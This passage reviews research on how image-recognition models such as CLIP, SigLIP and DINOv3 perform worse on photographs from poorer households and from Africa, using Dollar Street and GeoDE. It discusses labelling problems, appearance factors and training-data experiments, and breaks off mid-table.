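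Shankar and colleagues plotted likelihoods and did not calculate an accuracy gap, so their results can't be compared directly with later ones. The results may also understate the problem, because the workers used web search and an image classifier helped select the pictures from the 15 countries. A picture of a bridegroom whom existing software could not recognise was therefore less likely to be included in the test.

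DeVries and colleagues measured accuracy by household income, using an early version of Dollar Street with 264 homes in 54 countries. They tested the February 2019 versions of five commercial services (Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and IBM Watson) and one open model. For photographs covering 117 topics, annotators judged whether any of a system's top five answers matched the Dollar Street label.

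Average accuracy was about 10% lower (apparently percentage points) on photographs from households with less than $50 a month than on those from households with more than $3,500. All six systems showed the same pattern. For example, all six identified soap in a Nepalese home as food, while their answers for soap in a British home included "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser". Most of those answers don't name soap either, so the scores depend on how lenient the annotators were. All the annotators lived in the United States, though DeVries and colleagues judged from examples that this had little effect.

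They also found accuracy about 15 points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. This is less certain than the income result because the dataset averaged about five homes per country, while each income band combines homes from many countries. Suppose accuracy typically varies by 10 points from home to home. The average for five homes then has a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, however many pictures each home supplies. The difference between two such countries has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, which a 15-point difference only slightly exceeds.

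In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea used CLIP to measure the similarity between each Dollar Street picture and its topic name, then averaged the scores within each of four income bands. For the smallest of three CLIP models, the averages from poorest to richest were 0.233, 0.250, 0.257 and 0.256. Differences this small can matter, since a margin of 0.02 was enough for the Burundian stove in the earlier example to be labelled a fireplace. Scores stopped rising once income passed about $700 a month, and the two larger models showed the same levelling off, so the disadvantage is mostly at the bottom of the income range.

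CLIP missed 86.5% of pictures from the poorest band. If a topic has 400 pictures, the test ranks every picture in the dataset by its similarity to the topic name and counts any picture of that topic outside the top 400 as missed. This differs from a usual error rate because pictures from rich homes can fill the top places, so CLIP can miss a picture from a poor home that it would have named correctly from a list of labels.

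For toilet paper, CLIP found 7.3% of the pictures from the poorest income band and 86.5% of those from the richest. But some of the poorer homes' pictures show grass, leaves, newspaper or water, because Dollar Street labels things by function. These ambiguous labels probably explain a good part of the gap, though the study's results don't show how much. The pattern extends beyond such cases, since 137 of the 199 topics with pictures from all four bands showed a similar trend.

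### Progress across nearly a hundred models

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models' large gains on standard tests carry over to pictures from poor homes. They used 98 models of 16 designs. About 80 were classifiers limited to ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and most of the rest were versions of CLIP. They published a revised version of the paper as *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024).

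For each test, they plotted the models' accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line. The slope is the number of points gained on the test for each point gained on ImageNet. Besides Dollar Street, they used four tests derived from or closely related to ImageNet: ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-Rendition (artistic versions) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings).

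| Test | Net improvement, in points | Slope | Slope relative to Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 18.9 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 37.7 | 1.18 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 63.0 | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 73.4 | 1.50 | 2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 51.8 | 1.46 | 2.8 |

Richards and colleagues concluded from these results that progress on ImageNet was 2.5 times as fast as progress on global data. That figure compares the four related tests, not ImageNet itself, with Dollar Street. Accuracy on ImageNet rose about 1.9 times as fast as accuracy on Dollar Street (1/0.53). The contrast is also weaker for GeoDE, where the net improvement was 33.5 points, compared with 37.7 for ImageNet-V2.

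They defined regional disparity as the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions,

$$\Delta=\max_{i,j}|P_i-P_j|$$

where $P_i$ is the model's accuracy on region $i$. In practice this meant Europe minus Africa. On Dollar Street the disparity rose from 5.4 points among the weakest models to 19.1 among the strongest, so it more than tripled. Accuracy improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe.

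"Tripled" refers to the difference in disparity between weak and strong models, not a change over time. Some of the models, such as the compact networks TinyNet and MobileNet-V3, are weak because they are small, and are newer than the widely used ResNets. ResNets already had an average disparity of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model, so much of the tripling lies between the weakest models and the ResNets. Some of it also arises because a model that recognises little anywhere has a small gap, as described above.

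Richards and colleagues tested whether five techniques that make classifiers more robust to altered images would also narrow the disparity. A ResNet's Dollar Street disparity was 15.2 points without them and between 13.5 and 16.2 points with them. Only AugMix, which trains on blends of distorted copies of each picture, narrowed the disparity on both Dollar Street and GeoDE, by less than two points. Larger models and larger training sets showed no clear benefit, though the error bars were too wide to establish a trend.

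Retraining only a classifier's last layer on Dollar Street pictures had a much bigger effect. The last layer converts the features a model has extracted into a label. Dollar Street accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the regional disparity fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. On the GeoDE categories that overlap with Dollar Street, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.0% and the disparity fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

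Richards and colleagues take this as a sign that representative data is promising. It also suggests that the original accuracy of 23.5% was low largely because of a labelling problem. The rest of the network stayed the same, so its features must already have distinguished most of the objects, and the new layer mainly had to learn Dollar Street's labels for them. Using only 5% of the training pictures raised accuracy to 52.8%. The disparity results are less stable, since a second run with the full training set left GeoDE's disparity at 4.3 points, barely below its starting value.

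In another experiment, they fine-tuned a classifier on samples of Dollar Street that were equal in size but ranged from half Western to entirely Western. The disparity between Europe and Africa roughly doubled as the Western share rose from half to all. This is evidence that skewed data contributes to the disparity, at least in fine-tuning on a small dataset.

### Why Dollar Street and GeoDE disagree

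On GeoDE, models with better ImageNet accuracy had neither wider nor narrower regional disparities. Accuracy rose at similar rates in all regions, and the disparity was 5.0 points on average for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. Richards and colleagues describe the results on the two datasets as very similar. They are similar in that progress did not close the disparity on either dataset, but the disparity widened only on Dollar Street.

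The way they scored the ImageNet classifiers may be part of the reason. These models can answer only with ImageNet categories, so each dataset needs a list of acceptable answers. For GeoDE, the list accepts as many as 25 categories for one object, and a "house" can be a mobile home, a barn or a cliff dwelling. For Dollar Street, each topic has one acceptable answer, and some of these assume a wealthy home:

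| Dollar Street topic | Only accepted ImageNet answer |
|---|---|
| Doing dishes | Dishwasher |
| Washing clothes/cleaning | Washing machine |
| Source of cool | Electric fan |
| Cooking pots | Skillet |
| Home | Manufactured home |

A model shown a photograph of a family washing plates in a basin is marked wrong unless it answers "dishwasher". As classifiers get better at recognising dishwashers, their scores rise on photographs from homes that have one and stay the same on photographs from homes that don't. This would widen the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes even if the models were improving equally on both at recognising what is actually in the pictures.

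The CLIP models choose among Dollar Street's own topic names instead of this list. Some of those names overlap, such as "couch" and "sofa", or "source of light", "reading light" and "light source in kitchen". A model that picks the wrong one loses points even though it has identified the object correctly. This overlap affects photographs from rich homes too, so it lowers scores generally and needn't create a gap.

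*Culture Affordance Atlas* offers a possible remedy. OpenAI's GPT-4o described what the object in each of 270 topics is for, and 21 people in seven countries checked the quality of the descriptions. Researchers could then test models separately on what an object is and what the family uses it for. Rescoring the 98 models this way would show how much of the widening comes from labels.

However, some of the disparity remains on GeoDE, where the labels are cleaner and the pictures more uniform, so neither labels nor poor-quality photographs can explain all of it. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea found that Dollar Street's typical image size and resolution vary little between locations, but lighting or clutter may still differ.

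The other large difference between the two datasets is income, since probably few of GeoDE's online workers were very poor. Most of Dollar Street's European homes are in the upper half of its income range, and about half of its African homes are in the lower half, so comparing Europe with Africa on Dollar Street partly compares rich homes with poor ones. If models have improved more slowly on photographs from poor homes, rather than on those from African homes as such, the disparity would widen on Dollar Street but not on GeoDE, as it did.

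### Separating region from income

Richards and colleagues ran a small check on this with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, comparing European and African homes within the same income quartile. They reported results for the two middle quartiles.

| Income quartile | Accuracy, Europe | Accuracy, Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Q3 | 51.9% | 45.2% |

Europe leads by about 7 to 9 points within each quartile, and the two quartiles differ by about the same amount within each region. On this evidence, region and income matter about equally. The best CLIP model had an overall disparity of 17.0 points. If this model's disparity was similar, comparing households of similar income removes about half of it.

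These figures are rough. Each quartile spans a wide range of incomes, so its African homes may still be poorer than its European ones, and each cell may contain few homes. The comparison also leaves out the poorest quartile, where CLIP's scores were lowest. DeVries and colleagues likewise concluded that income affected accuracy beyond its correlation with geography.

### Results since 2025

More recent image encoders still show large income gaps. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports the gap in zero-shot accuracy on Dollar Street between the income levels with the highest and lowest scores. It was about 28 to 31 points for various sizes of SigLIP 2 and about 30 to 32 for the original SigLIP. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 10% gap that DeVries and colleagues found in 2019, because the earlier test was much more forgiving. It gave each system five attempts and let a person decide whether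 any of them matched.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv3, a Meta image encoder that learns mainly from pictures without captions, does 23% worse on the lowest income group than on the highest. The middle and high groups score about the same, which matches the levelling off in CLIP's scores. The difference between Europe and Africa is over 14%, down from over 17% for its predecessor, DINOv2. These differences are relative, so they shouldn't be compared directly with SigLIP 2's, which are in percentage points.

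*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) is the most recent analysis of how the gap changes as models improve. The STAMP score predicts how well a model will handle unfamiliar pictures, using only familiar ones. It compares how much the model's outputs differ between pictures of the same category with how much they differ between pictures of different categories. A high score means the outputs depend mostly on what the object is. Across 27 ImageNet classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, so it works as a rough measure of model quality.

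Classifiers with higher STAMP scores had wider income gaps in percentage points (a correlation of 0.75), which agrees with the pattern Richards and colleagues found for regions. But the gap relative to the level of accuracy showed no significant trend. Its correlation with STAMP score was −0.38, which suggests narrowing but just misses the usual threshold of significance for 27 models. As with Models A and B, better classifiers gained more percentage points on richer homes, but their relative gaps were not clearly wider.

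The sample includes only households with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, the poorest quarter of Dollar Street pictures came from households on $195 or less, and the richest quarter from households on more than $2,000. The analysis therefore covers roughly the middle half of the dataset and excludes the homes where earlier models did worst. The models are also older than the analysis's date suggests, since all 27 are conventional classifiers rather than current assistants.

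No published test appears to report, by income or region, how accurately current multimodal assistants name objects in Dollar Street or GeoDE, so the size of any income gap in their object recognition is unknown. *Beyond Words* (2025) shows multimodal models Dollar Street's family photographs, but it examines whether the pictures change the models' answers to questions about values.

The older results are a poor guide to an assistant's accuracy, because an assistant doesn't always have the same weaknesses as its encoder. A new test would also need new photographs, because Dollar Street has been public for years and its pictures may be in an assistant's training data. Testing on those pictures could overstate how well the assistant performs in homes that no one has photographed.

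## Why the same object is misread

DeVries and colleagues suggested three explanations for the errors they found on photographs from poor homes. The object may look different. For example, two of the six systems they tested gave "beer" as an answer for a Philippine family's spices. The object may also appear in an unexpected setting, such as toothbrushes in a home without a bathroom. Or the label may name a product that the household doesn't own. Dollar Street's "refrigerators" category, for example, includes pots and pans used to keep things cool.

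DeVries and colleagues supported these explanations only with selected pictures. More varied training pictures might help models with unfamiliar objects and settings, but they won't fix misleading labels, which are a fault in the test.

### Marking how pictures differ

For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Laura Gustafson and colleagues at Meta had ten annotators mark the factors that distinguished each Dollar Street picture from three prototypes of its category. The annotators chose from sixteen factors, including texture, colour, shape, pattern, pose, background, lighting, size, occlusion (something blocking the view) and subcategory (the type or breed of thing). On average, they marked 3.2 factors per picture.

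Annotators ticked pose, background and pattern most often at every income level. The clearest difference was in texture, which they ticked for 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

To compare two income groups, Gustafson and colleagues calculated how the ticks for each category of object were spread across the factors. If factor $k$ has share $p_k$ in one group and $q_k$ in the other, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the groups is

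$$D=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}},\qquad m_k=\frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

The distance is 0 when the two groups' shares are identical and 1 when the groups have no factor in common. Suppose 60% of the ticks for poor homes' roofs are for subcategory, 30% for pose and 10% for colour, while the shares for rich homes' roofs are 20%, 30% and 50%. The distance is then about 0.42. However, the measure can miss real differences. If poor homes' roofs stood out for their grey iron and rich homes' roofs for their red tiles, annotators would tick "colour" for both, and the distance would be 0.

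Roofs differed most between low and high incomes, mainly in subcategory, pose and size. Diapers differed in colour, shape and texture, and kitchen sinks in shape, pose and background. Pens and phones hardly differed. The quarter of categories with the largest distances lost about three times as much accuracy between income groups as the quarter with the smallest. Some link like this is almost guaranteed, because the prototypes were mostly pictures that an existing model had recognized easily.

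### Which differences go with errors

Gustafson and colleagues then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{P(\text{factor}\mid\text{error})-P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

Texture has a ratio of +0.88 for CLIP's errors across the whole sample, which means annotators ticked it 88% more often for misclassified pictures than for all pictures. For example, the ratio would be +0.88 if they ticked texture for 5% of all pictures and 9.4% of the misclassified ones. The table shows the leading factors for each group of pictures.

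| Pictures | Factors most associated with CLIP's errors |
|---|---|
| Low-income homes | Texture +1.7, occlusion +1.2, darker lighting +0.9 |
| High-income homes | Smaller object +2.8 |
| Africa | Texture +1.6, occlusion +0.9, darker lighting +0.8 |
| Europe | Smaller object +2.8, multiple objects +0.7 |
| The Americas | Smaller object +1.2, multiple objects +0.3 |

The pattern in Asia was close to the overall one, in which texture, occlusion and smaller objects are the leading factors. The rows for Africa and low-income homes are similar partly because they cover many of the same pictures. Of the 3,842 pictures the team grouped as low-income, 2,141 are African and none are European.

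The texture figure for low-income homes may overstate the link between texture and CLIP's errors. The formula is unclear about whether the baseline is low-income pictures or all pictures. Annotators ticked texture for about 10% of low-income pictures but about 5% of the whole sample when the groups are weighted by size. With all pictures as the baseline, the ratio would be about +1 even if texture had no effect on which low-income pictures CLIP got wrong.

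Ratios for single categories are even less reliable. For toilet paper in low-income homes, errors were associated with texture (+3.3) and shape (+2.7), and for kitchen sinks they were associated with colour (+0.5) and background (+0.3). For sofas, texture had a ratio of +7.2 in Africa but was not among the top three factors in low-income homes, although more than half of the low-income pictures are African. The number of misclassified sofas is probably small in both cases.

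Occlusion and darkness are conditions of the photograph and have little to do with the object's design. The way people take pictures can matter a great deal, since a classifier trained by Ramaswamy and colleagues could tell GeoDE pictures from Dollar Street pictures with 96.1% accuracy. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between image resolution and accuracy, so resolution seems to matter little.

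### Training against texture

If reliance on texture causes errors, a model that relies on it less should do better. Gustafson and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. The training method repaints pictures in the styles of unrelated paintings, so an object's surface gives fewer clues to what it is.

| Pictures | Standard, top-five accuracy | Less texture-reliant, top-five accuracy |
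|---|---|---|
| All | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Texture ticked, low-income homes | 25.2% | 29.3% |
| Texture ticked, Africa | 18.6% | 21.6% |
| Texture ticked, Asia | 24.4% | 25.0% |

The 4.1-point gain for low-income homes probably depends on very few pictures. If these homes supply the same share of the annotated pictures as of the whole collection, annotators ticked texture for about 250 of their pictures, and 4.1 points is about ten pictures. The comparison also gives no figure for texture-ticked pictures from rich homes, so it doesn't show that the income gap narrowed.

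There is also reason to doubt that texture explains the gain. The belief that these networks depend mainly on texture comes from tests that combined one object's shape with another's surface. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. Repainted training pictures may therefore help by making a network more robust in general.

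### Telling the model where the picture comes from

Changing the prompt without changing the model also tests the appearance explanation. If CLIP associates "stove" mainly with Western stoves, a more specific prompt should help it recognise others. In *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "a photo of a stove in Burundi". Across three versions of CLIP, adding the country raised accuracy on African pictures by 1.5, 2.7 and 5.4 points. Accuracy on pictures from the Americas changed by between −0.8 and +1.0 points.

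They also added descriptions, written by the language model GPT-3, of how an object tends to look in each country. With both additions, the difference between Europe and Africa fell from 17.4 points to 14.7 for the most accurate version of CLIP, but did not fall for another. CLIP had evidently learned some useful information about how objects look in Africa that went unused with the plain prompt, but most of the difference remained.

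Adding country names to prompts can improve results for some pictures and worsen them for others. In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, country names improved retrieval of pictures from lower-income homes in 38 of 42 countries, and brought up pit latrines and leaves used as toilet paper that the plain English prompts had missed. But a country name seems to replace one narrow idea of a toilet with another. The names of poor countries raised recall for the poorest quarter of pictures by 9.7 points and lowered it for the richest quarter by 22.5 points.

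### Objects in unexpected settings

Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, trained a classifier on Dollar Street pictures from North America and Europe and tested it on pictures from Asia, Africa and South America. Toothbrushes were mostly in bathrooms in the training pictures, but their surroundings varied much more in the test pictures. Heat maps showing which parts of a picture influenced the classifier's wrong answers often highlighted the background. However, the heat maps are selected examples, and the study did not measure how much of the accuracy loss came from objects' surroundings.

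To measure changes in the type of object, the researchers grouped similar-looking pictures within each category and compared the mix of groups between regions. For cleaning equipment, the groups roughly separated brooms, mops and vacuum cleaners. Among the 40 categories whose mix changed most, bigger changes went with bigger accuracy losses (correlation 0.44). This supports the appearance explanation, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy loss between categories.

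Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, tried to separate the causes more formally, using Flickr pictures from the United States and Asia. They treat a picture as a background $b$ and a foreground object $f$, with a category label $y$, and write

$$P(b,f,y)=P(b\mid y)\,P(f\mid y)\,P(y)$$

The three terms stand for setting, design and how common the category is. The formula assumes that an object's design and setting are unrelated within a category. That is doubtful for household goods, since a charcoal stove is more likely than an electric range to be outdoors.

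A classifier trained on the American object pictures scored 19.4 points lower on Asian ones. When Kalluri and colleagues gave each category a similar number of pictures, the drop shrank to 15.4 points. Differences in how common the categories were therefore explain perhaps a fifth of the drop, and setting and design together may explain much of the rest. Their examples include a setting error, in which the classifier focused on the background and mistook a kitchen for an art studio, and a design error, in which it focused on an oil lamp but called it a bouquet. Accuracy also fell notably for animals, which look much the same in both regions but live in different surroundings.

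Image generators offer indirect evidence that settings vary more than objects do. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) reports that coverage of real backgrounds was twice as high for the best-served region as for the worst, while coverage of objects was 1.2 times as high.

Gustafson and colleagues found that background was not among the three leading factors for errors on images from low-income homes overall, though it was the leading factor for showers (+0.9) and living rooms (+0.8) in those homes. A room consists mostly of what annotators would call background, so setting and appearance are hard to tell apart in these categories.

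### Labels that name a product

Annotators for Gustafson and colleagues could also reject a picture's label, and did so for 2,476 pictures (18.1%). The team then showed these disputed pictures to people from several countries. Those from the region where a picture was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and those from elsewhere 46.8%. Gustafson and colleagues concluded that regional differences in what words mean were not a major problem. But the same figures suggest that many labels were poor regardless of where the viewer came from.

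The table gives the rejection rates for disputed pictures in six of the ten categories that differed most between low and high incomes.

| Category | Label rejected | Main differences between low and high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet paper | 88.4% | Colour, pose, background |
| Sofas | 77.8% | Colour, texture, multiple objects |
| Diapers | 72.0% | Colour, shape, texture |
| Kitchen sinks | 64.5% | Shape, pose, background |
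| Radios | 60.4% | Colour, shape, subcategory |
| Ceilings | 15.0% | Pose, subcategory, texture |

The first five categories are also among the ten with the highest rejection rates, so much of the apparent difference in appearance may come from photos of different objects. Leaves labelled "toilet paper" have an unusual texture and shape for toilet paper, and CLIP's errors in that category would correlate with texture and shape even if it recognised the leaves perfectly. Ceilings are better evidence for the appearance explanation, because most people accepted the label and the pictures still differed by income.

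*Culture Affordance Atlas* (December 2025) is the most direct test of the label explanation. An affordance is a use that an object offers. Joan Nwatu, Longju Bai and colleagues relabelled Dollar Street by function in four steps.

1. GPT-4o wrote a sentence on what the object in each of 270 topics does. The team removed the topic's name, so that "bed" became "object that provides a place to sleep".
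2. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, wrote a caption for each picture.
3. GPT-4 picked out the thing in the caption that served the function, such as a straw mat.
4. The researchers spot-checked the results and corrected 1,458 object names by hand.

GPT-4o classified an average of 38.25% of the pictures in each topic as showing something other than the topic. For example, the "toothpaste" in a Malawian home living on $84 a month was charcoal. Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disputed about half that share of labels, though the two studies covered different sets of pictures and GPT-4o may have applied a stricter standard.

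Three people in each of seven countries (China, India, Ethiopia, Nigeria, the United States, Romania and Russia) judged whether the functional descriptions fitted 30 pictures. They approved 90% on average, from 86.67% in Nigeria to 96.67% in Romania. Raters agreed 80% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.27. Such measures tend to be low when nearly every answer is "yes", and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.83. The raters did not check the objects' names, so the 38.25% figure depends mainly on the models' output.

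Nwatu, Bai and colleagues then had CLIP and SigLIP 2 retrieve pictures by function instead of by topic name. The gap in recall between the richer and poorer halves of each topic's pictures shrank by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2. CLIP's overall recall also fell, so its gap may have narrowed partly because results for richer homes got worse. CLIP also sometimes reacted to single words. When asked for something "that cleans dishes and utensils", it retrieved cooking utensils.

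Prompts that combined name and function, such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. Recall rose markedly for poorer homes and fell slightly for richer ones, and CLIP's average similarity scores no longer rose with income. This is good evidence that product names contribute to the measured gap, though a control for the extra words would make it stronger. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* found that even neutral additions such as "a home" moved recall in the same direction, though not significantly.

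Translating the original labels into local languages doesn't solve the problem, because the French term for "toilet paper" still refers to the same product. In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, labels in a country's main non-English language did worse than English ones on lower-income pictures in 35 of 39 countries, partly because the model and the translation software were weaker in those languages.

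### Whether scarcity is the cause

None of these associations proves that scarce training data caused the errors. A dark picture of a sofa under a cloth may be hard for any model, however many similar pictures it was trained on. Gustafson and colleagues checked whether models were more accurate on categories with more training pictures in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The correlations were only 0.10 to 0.22, and they concluded that imbalance between categories explained very little. But a toilet category can have thousands of pictures and none of pit latrines, so the check cannot rule out geographic or economic skew within categories. They could not run this check for CLIP because its training data is private.

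Nwatu, Bai and colleagues looked for 100 of their rarest objects in the category lists of seven image datasets, and 34 were not on any of the lists. The missing objects include charcoal stoves and clay pots, but also LED lights and laundry pods. A dataset may still contain many pictures of charcoal stoves labeled "stove", so a missing category is weak evidence that the pictures are missing.

Kalluri and colleagues' reverse test is more informative. A classifier trained on their Asian pictures scored 60.4% on Asian objects and 40.4% on American ones, so the American-trained classifier did not do worse on Asian pictures simply because they were harder. The origin of the training data is therefore a likely cause in their setting, but they compared two broad regions using Flickr photographs, not rich and poor homes.

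## Training experiments that change the data

To find out whether skewed web data harms a contrastive model, researchers have to train at least two such models from scratch that differ only in their training data. Each of the nine models that Pouget and colleagues trained for their main comparison took about 40,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips, so few groups outside large companies can repeat the work.

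### English captions or the whole web

Pouget and colleagues took their English-only, worldwide and translated training sets from WebLI, a private Google collection of image-text pairs from the public web. The translated set has the same pictures as the worldwide one, but all its captions are in English. The researchers trained three small SigLIP models on each set and showed each model 10 billion pairs.

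| Test | English | Worldwide | Translated worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption of a COCO picture | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The effect is clearest in the landmark test. A model trained on English image-text pairs mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. The models trained on worldwide data identified both correctly.

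Average accuracy on Dollar Street differs little with the training data, but the gap between income groups changes more. The English-trained models correctly named 29.9% of objects in homes living on up to $200 a month and 62.4% in homes living on more than $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. Since only the data differed, this is good evidence that English filtering causes part of the income gap, though only about a sixth of it.

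The gap may have narrowed partly because results got worse for richer homes. Average accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, and accuracy fell on pictures from North America and Europe. The poorest homes would have gained 5.1 points if accuracy for the richest had stayed at 62.4%, but only 3.1 points if it had fallen by 2.

The size of the change is also uncertain because the test is small. Dollar Street's test portion has 4,307 pictures, or about 1,077 for each of four equal income bands. The standard error of the gap is then

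$$\sqrt{\frac{0.299\times0.701}{1077}+\frac{0.624\times0.376}{1077}}\approx 0.020$$

or 2 points. Comparing models on the same pictures cancels some of this error, while the similarity of pictures from one home adds to it. A change of 5 points is probably real, but a change of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance.

The untranslated worldwide data raised Dollar Street accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. This may be partly because the test labels are in English, while much of these models' training data was in other languages.

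To examine the image encoder without any text, Pouget and colleagues introduced a geolocalization test. They leave the encoder unchanged, give it a few labelled pictures from each place and fit a simple classifier to its output. If each row of $X$ is the encoder's list of numbers for one picture, and $Y$ records where each picture comes from, the classifier's weights $W$ are

$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

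where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. For a new picture with list $x$, the classifier picks the place with the highest score in $xW$.

With ten labelled pictures for each of GeoDE's six regions, the English-trained encoders identified the region of 32.0% of pictures, compared with about 17% for guessing. The worldwide encoders reached 40.5%, and those trained on translated text reached 41.1%. Both kinds of worldwide training therefore led the encoders to learn much more about place than English training did. Translation seems to help mainly by connecting what the encoder has learned to English labels.

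These scores may be somewhat inflated. Pouget and colleagues shuffled GeoDE's pictures before dividing them into training and test sets, and each worker had supplied about 14 on average, so the classifier could sometimes have recognised a worker's home or camera instead of the region. That would probably help all the encoders, so it matters less when comparing them.

### Keeping the ImageNet score

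Training on translated worldwide data lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points, which gives developers a reason to keep the English filter. Pouget and colleagues propose training on worldwide data first and then briefly on English pairs. They also tested the reverse order and a mix of the two sets throughout training. All the models in the table had the same total amount of training.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
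|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Translated worldwide only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Worldwide for five sixths of training, then English | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| English for five sixths of training, then worldwide | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Mixed throughout, five sixths from the English set | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Mixed throughout, half from the English set | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Ending training with English data restores the ImageNet score and keeps about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. An even mix keeps about 4.5 of those points and lowers the ImageNet score by 0.7 points, which looks like the better choice unless the ImageNet score matters a great deal. Training on English data first and worldwide data last does badly because it lowers the ImageNet score almost as much as worldwide data alone, with less than half of the landmark gain.

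A developer who already has a model trained on worldwide data can often add the brief English stage in about 50,000 steps, compared with 610,000 to train a new model. But Pouget and colleagues measured this compromise on landmarks and ImageNet and did not report it by household income. If results by income follow the same pattern as those on landmarks, the English stage would undo much of the 5-point narrowing.

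### Translating captions before the quality filter

Pouget and colleagues left out quality filtering in their main experiment, although most open datasets use it. Hong and colleagues found that DataComp's filter passed English image-caption pairs far more often than pairs in other languages and was more likely to keep data related to Western countries. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested whether translating captions into English before filtering would help more non-English pairs pass.

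The researchers started with 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, about a third of them in English, and ran all the captions through a translation model that covers 200 languages. They then used a filtering model to score the pairs and kept the best 20%. Scoring with the original captions kept 14.9 million pairs with English captions and 10.7 million others. Scoring with the translations kept 11.0 million pairs whose captions were originally in English and 14.6 million others. About a third of the selected images differed between the two sets.

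| Training set | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Original captions, filtered | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Captions translated, then filtered | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Both filtered sets combined | 33.6% | 72.5% |

The scores are low because the models are small and trained for only about eight hours on eight graphics processors. Translating the captions after filtering made the results worse, probably because machine translation garbles some captions. The improvement therefore comes from changing which pairs pass the filter.

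Captions also affect accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the newly selected pictures but replaced their captions with ones written by BLIP2, an image-captioning model, GeoDE accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.6% and ImageNet accuracy from 32.9% to 28.3%. But BLIP2 was trained on few non-English image-caption pairs, so it may have described unfamiliar objects badly.

Accuracy on ImageNet rose, unlike in Pouget and colleagues' experiment, probably because Nguyen and colleagues had far less data. Their English set held 16 million pairs, so the model saw each one about eight times, and new pairs from other languages probably helped more than repeating the English ones again. WebLI has billions of English pairs. A team with a small dataset may gain on every test by including other languages, while a large company may face a trade-off.

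Nguyen and colleagues report that translation helped Africa most when they kept the top 30% of pairs in each set, raising accuracy on African pictures in GeoDE by 5.5 points, compared with 4.2 on average. Africa, the region with the lowest accuracy, gained 2.1 points when they kept the top 20%, the setting that gave the best overall results. It gained 2.9 points when they kept the top 30% and used ten times as much training. Translation helped on African pictures in all three comparisons, but 5.5 points is a generous estimate of the gain.

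Accuracy on Dollar Street rose in all four income groups. Nguyen and colleagues do not say how much the gap between the groups changed, so their experiment adds little evidence about income disparities.

### One hundred billion pairs

A larger dataset should contain more pictures of rare things, even if their share stays the same. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, built a version of WebLI with 100 billion image-text pairs, about ten times as many as the largest datasets previously reported, and did not filter it by language or quality. They trained SigLIP models of three sizes on the full dataset and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs.

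Every model trained on 100 billion pairs, counting repeats, so a model with the smallest sample went through it a hundred times. The comparison therefore tests the effect of more varied data without more training. The table shows the change in accuracy from 10 billion to 100 billion distinct pairs.

| Test | Base model | Large model | Huge model |
|---|---|---|---|
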